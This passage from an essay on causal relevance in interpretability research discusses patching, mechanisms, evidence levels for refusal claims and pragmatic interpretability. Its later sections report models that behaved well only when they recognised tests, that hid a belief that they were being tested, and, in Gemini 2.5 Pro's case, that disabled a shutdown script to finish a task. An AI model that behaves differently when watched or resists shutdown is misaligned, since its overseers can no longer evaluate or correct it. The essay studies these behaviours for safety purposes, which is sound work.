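| Original prompt | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $c$ set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $g$ set to zero | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ patched from a prompt with the number 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
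| $g$ patched from a prompt with the number 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Zero ablation gives both activations the same score, although one supplies the answer and the other controls whether the model gives it. Patching from a prompt with a different number distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, in which researchers state what operation a component supposedly performs, then predict which quantities should change and which should not.

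Another example comes from neuroscience. If researchers temporarily silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they permanently destroy the region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The temporary silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so its immediate effect doesn't show that the region performs the lost function.

One could reply that a factor's role consists of further facts about relevance. To learn that $g$ is a switch, we ask what makes a difference to $g$ (the request, not the number) and what $g$ makes a difference to. Our imaginary tool could answer both questions if we let it explain internal activations as well as outputs. This seems mostly right, but a list of relevant factors doesn't show how they combine. If the output were $c + g - 1$, it would still be 3 on the original prompt, and both activations would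 still be relevant. We would need to know the output at other values of $c$ and $g$, and at some point we would be writing down the equation, not just listing its variables.

### Parts and their organisation

Philosophers of science who study mechanisms would say that a list of relevant parts leaves out how those parts are organised. Williams and colleagues describe a view on which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. On this view, explaining a network means describing which components do what and how they work together.

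Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook point out that highlighting the label as relevant to this result doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label and not on the apple. Researchers could explain that only after finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons also made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

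The label is a good answer if we ask why CLIP output "phone" for this picture and "apple" for the same picture without the label. But it doesn't explain why CLIP responds to written names as it does to the things they name, and the neurons do. The example shows that finding what was relevant to one output may not answer the question people care about, but it doesn't show that relevance is the wrong thing to look for.

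Organisation is harder to reduce to a list. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, a planning area on each side of the brain was active. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its normal activity returned soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each side seems able to keep the plan going and restore the other. A list naming both areas would be correct but would omit this relationship between them.

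Yet mechanists also need a test of relevance. A mechanism doesn't include everything in the system, and Kästner and Crook themselves define functional organisation as "the organised activities of their functionally relevant components". We therefore have to decide which components are relevant before we can describe their organisation. Even if our imaginary tool did that for us, we would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

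### Three levels of evidence

Joshi and colleagues locate the trouble in claims that go beyond their evidence. They use a classification from Judea Pearl with three levels, and apply it to refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ whether the model refuses. The three levels ask about

$$p(y \mid h), \qquad p\big(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)\big), \qquad y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$$

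where $\tilde h$ is a new value for the activations and $x_0$ is one particular prompt.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | We can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Can we induce refusal by changing the activations? | Changing them here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
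| Counterfactual | On a prompt that got a harmful answer, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The change works on other prompts |

Activations can correlate with a model's refusal of a request without causing it. An earlier layer might detect some property of the request, which both changes those activations and triggers the refusal by a different route. We could then predict refusal from the activations even if changing them had no effect on it.

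In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of evidence for 186 claims with the level implied by their wording. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, papers reported activation patching results with words like "encodes" or referred to "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Because they assigned common verbs to levels, some of the gap may come from how they read words that other researchers use loosely.

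The levels don't get steadily harder in a neural network. Counterfactual claims are the hardest to check about a patient, but with a network we can rerun the prompt. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That is plausible for a claim about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because we may not know how to change only that recognition, but it is too pessimistic for a claim about a specified change to specified activations. They add that anyone who claims necessity must say what they hold fixed, which is the problem of choosing witnesses.

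Our imaginary tool would prevent some of these overstatements, since it would distinguish a relevant activation from one that only correlates with refusal. It wouldn't prevent all of them, because generalising from tested cases is a separate difficulty, arguably as serious as relevance. A researcher could learn exactly which activations were relevant on 500 prompts and still be wrong about the next jailbreak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats explanations as statistical estimates that need stated uncertainties, and recalls that groups of neuroscientists got different results when studying the same question with the same data.

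### Useful tools without a full causal account

Some researchers doubt that they need the full explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks practical problems and measures progress by success on test tasks. Its reasons included the approximation error of sparse autoencoders, which showed no sign of going away, and self-repair, which stops causal interventions from giving clean information.

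Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This made the tests informative again, even though the researchers understood very little about how the model recognised a test.

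This is a good case for partial understanding, but it still depends on relevance. The 8% matters only if the model had been behaving well *because* it recognised the test, and not if subtracting the direction simply damaged the model. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. It also reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the bad behaviour.

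In another of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This causal experiment found a relevant factor without examining any activations, so for some questions the right candidates are sentences in the prompt.

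Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that his team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on their written reasoning. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.

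A monitor has to detect a problem, and a reliable correlation may be enough for that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. But during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods. Such a description can be a useful warning even if nobody knows whether the belief affected the model's answer.

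Lindsey writes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its context drove its decisions. Those are questions about causal relevance. Under the new priorities, researchers no longer try to explain everything a network does, but finding the relevant causes becomes more urgent for the behaviours that matter most.

In a broader reply to the pragmatists, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real one. Google DeepMind concedes this danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of these admissions but fail on a model that deceived people strategically.

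But we can also find such a failure without a causal account. A Google DeepMind team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but when it tried them, they mostly didn't. Trying a tool in new settings often takes less work than explaining why it works, and for current models it may be enough. Testing helps less with the models the team says it ultimately cares about, which don't exist yet. To predict whether a lie detector will work on one of those, we need some idea of what the detector responds to and whether the new model will still depend on that.
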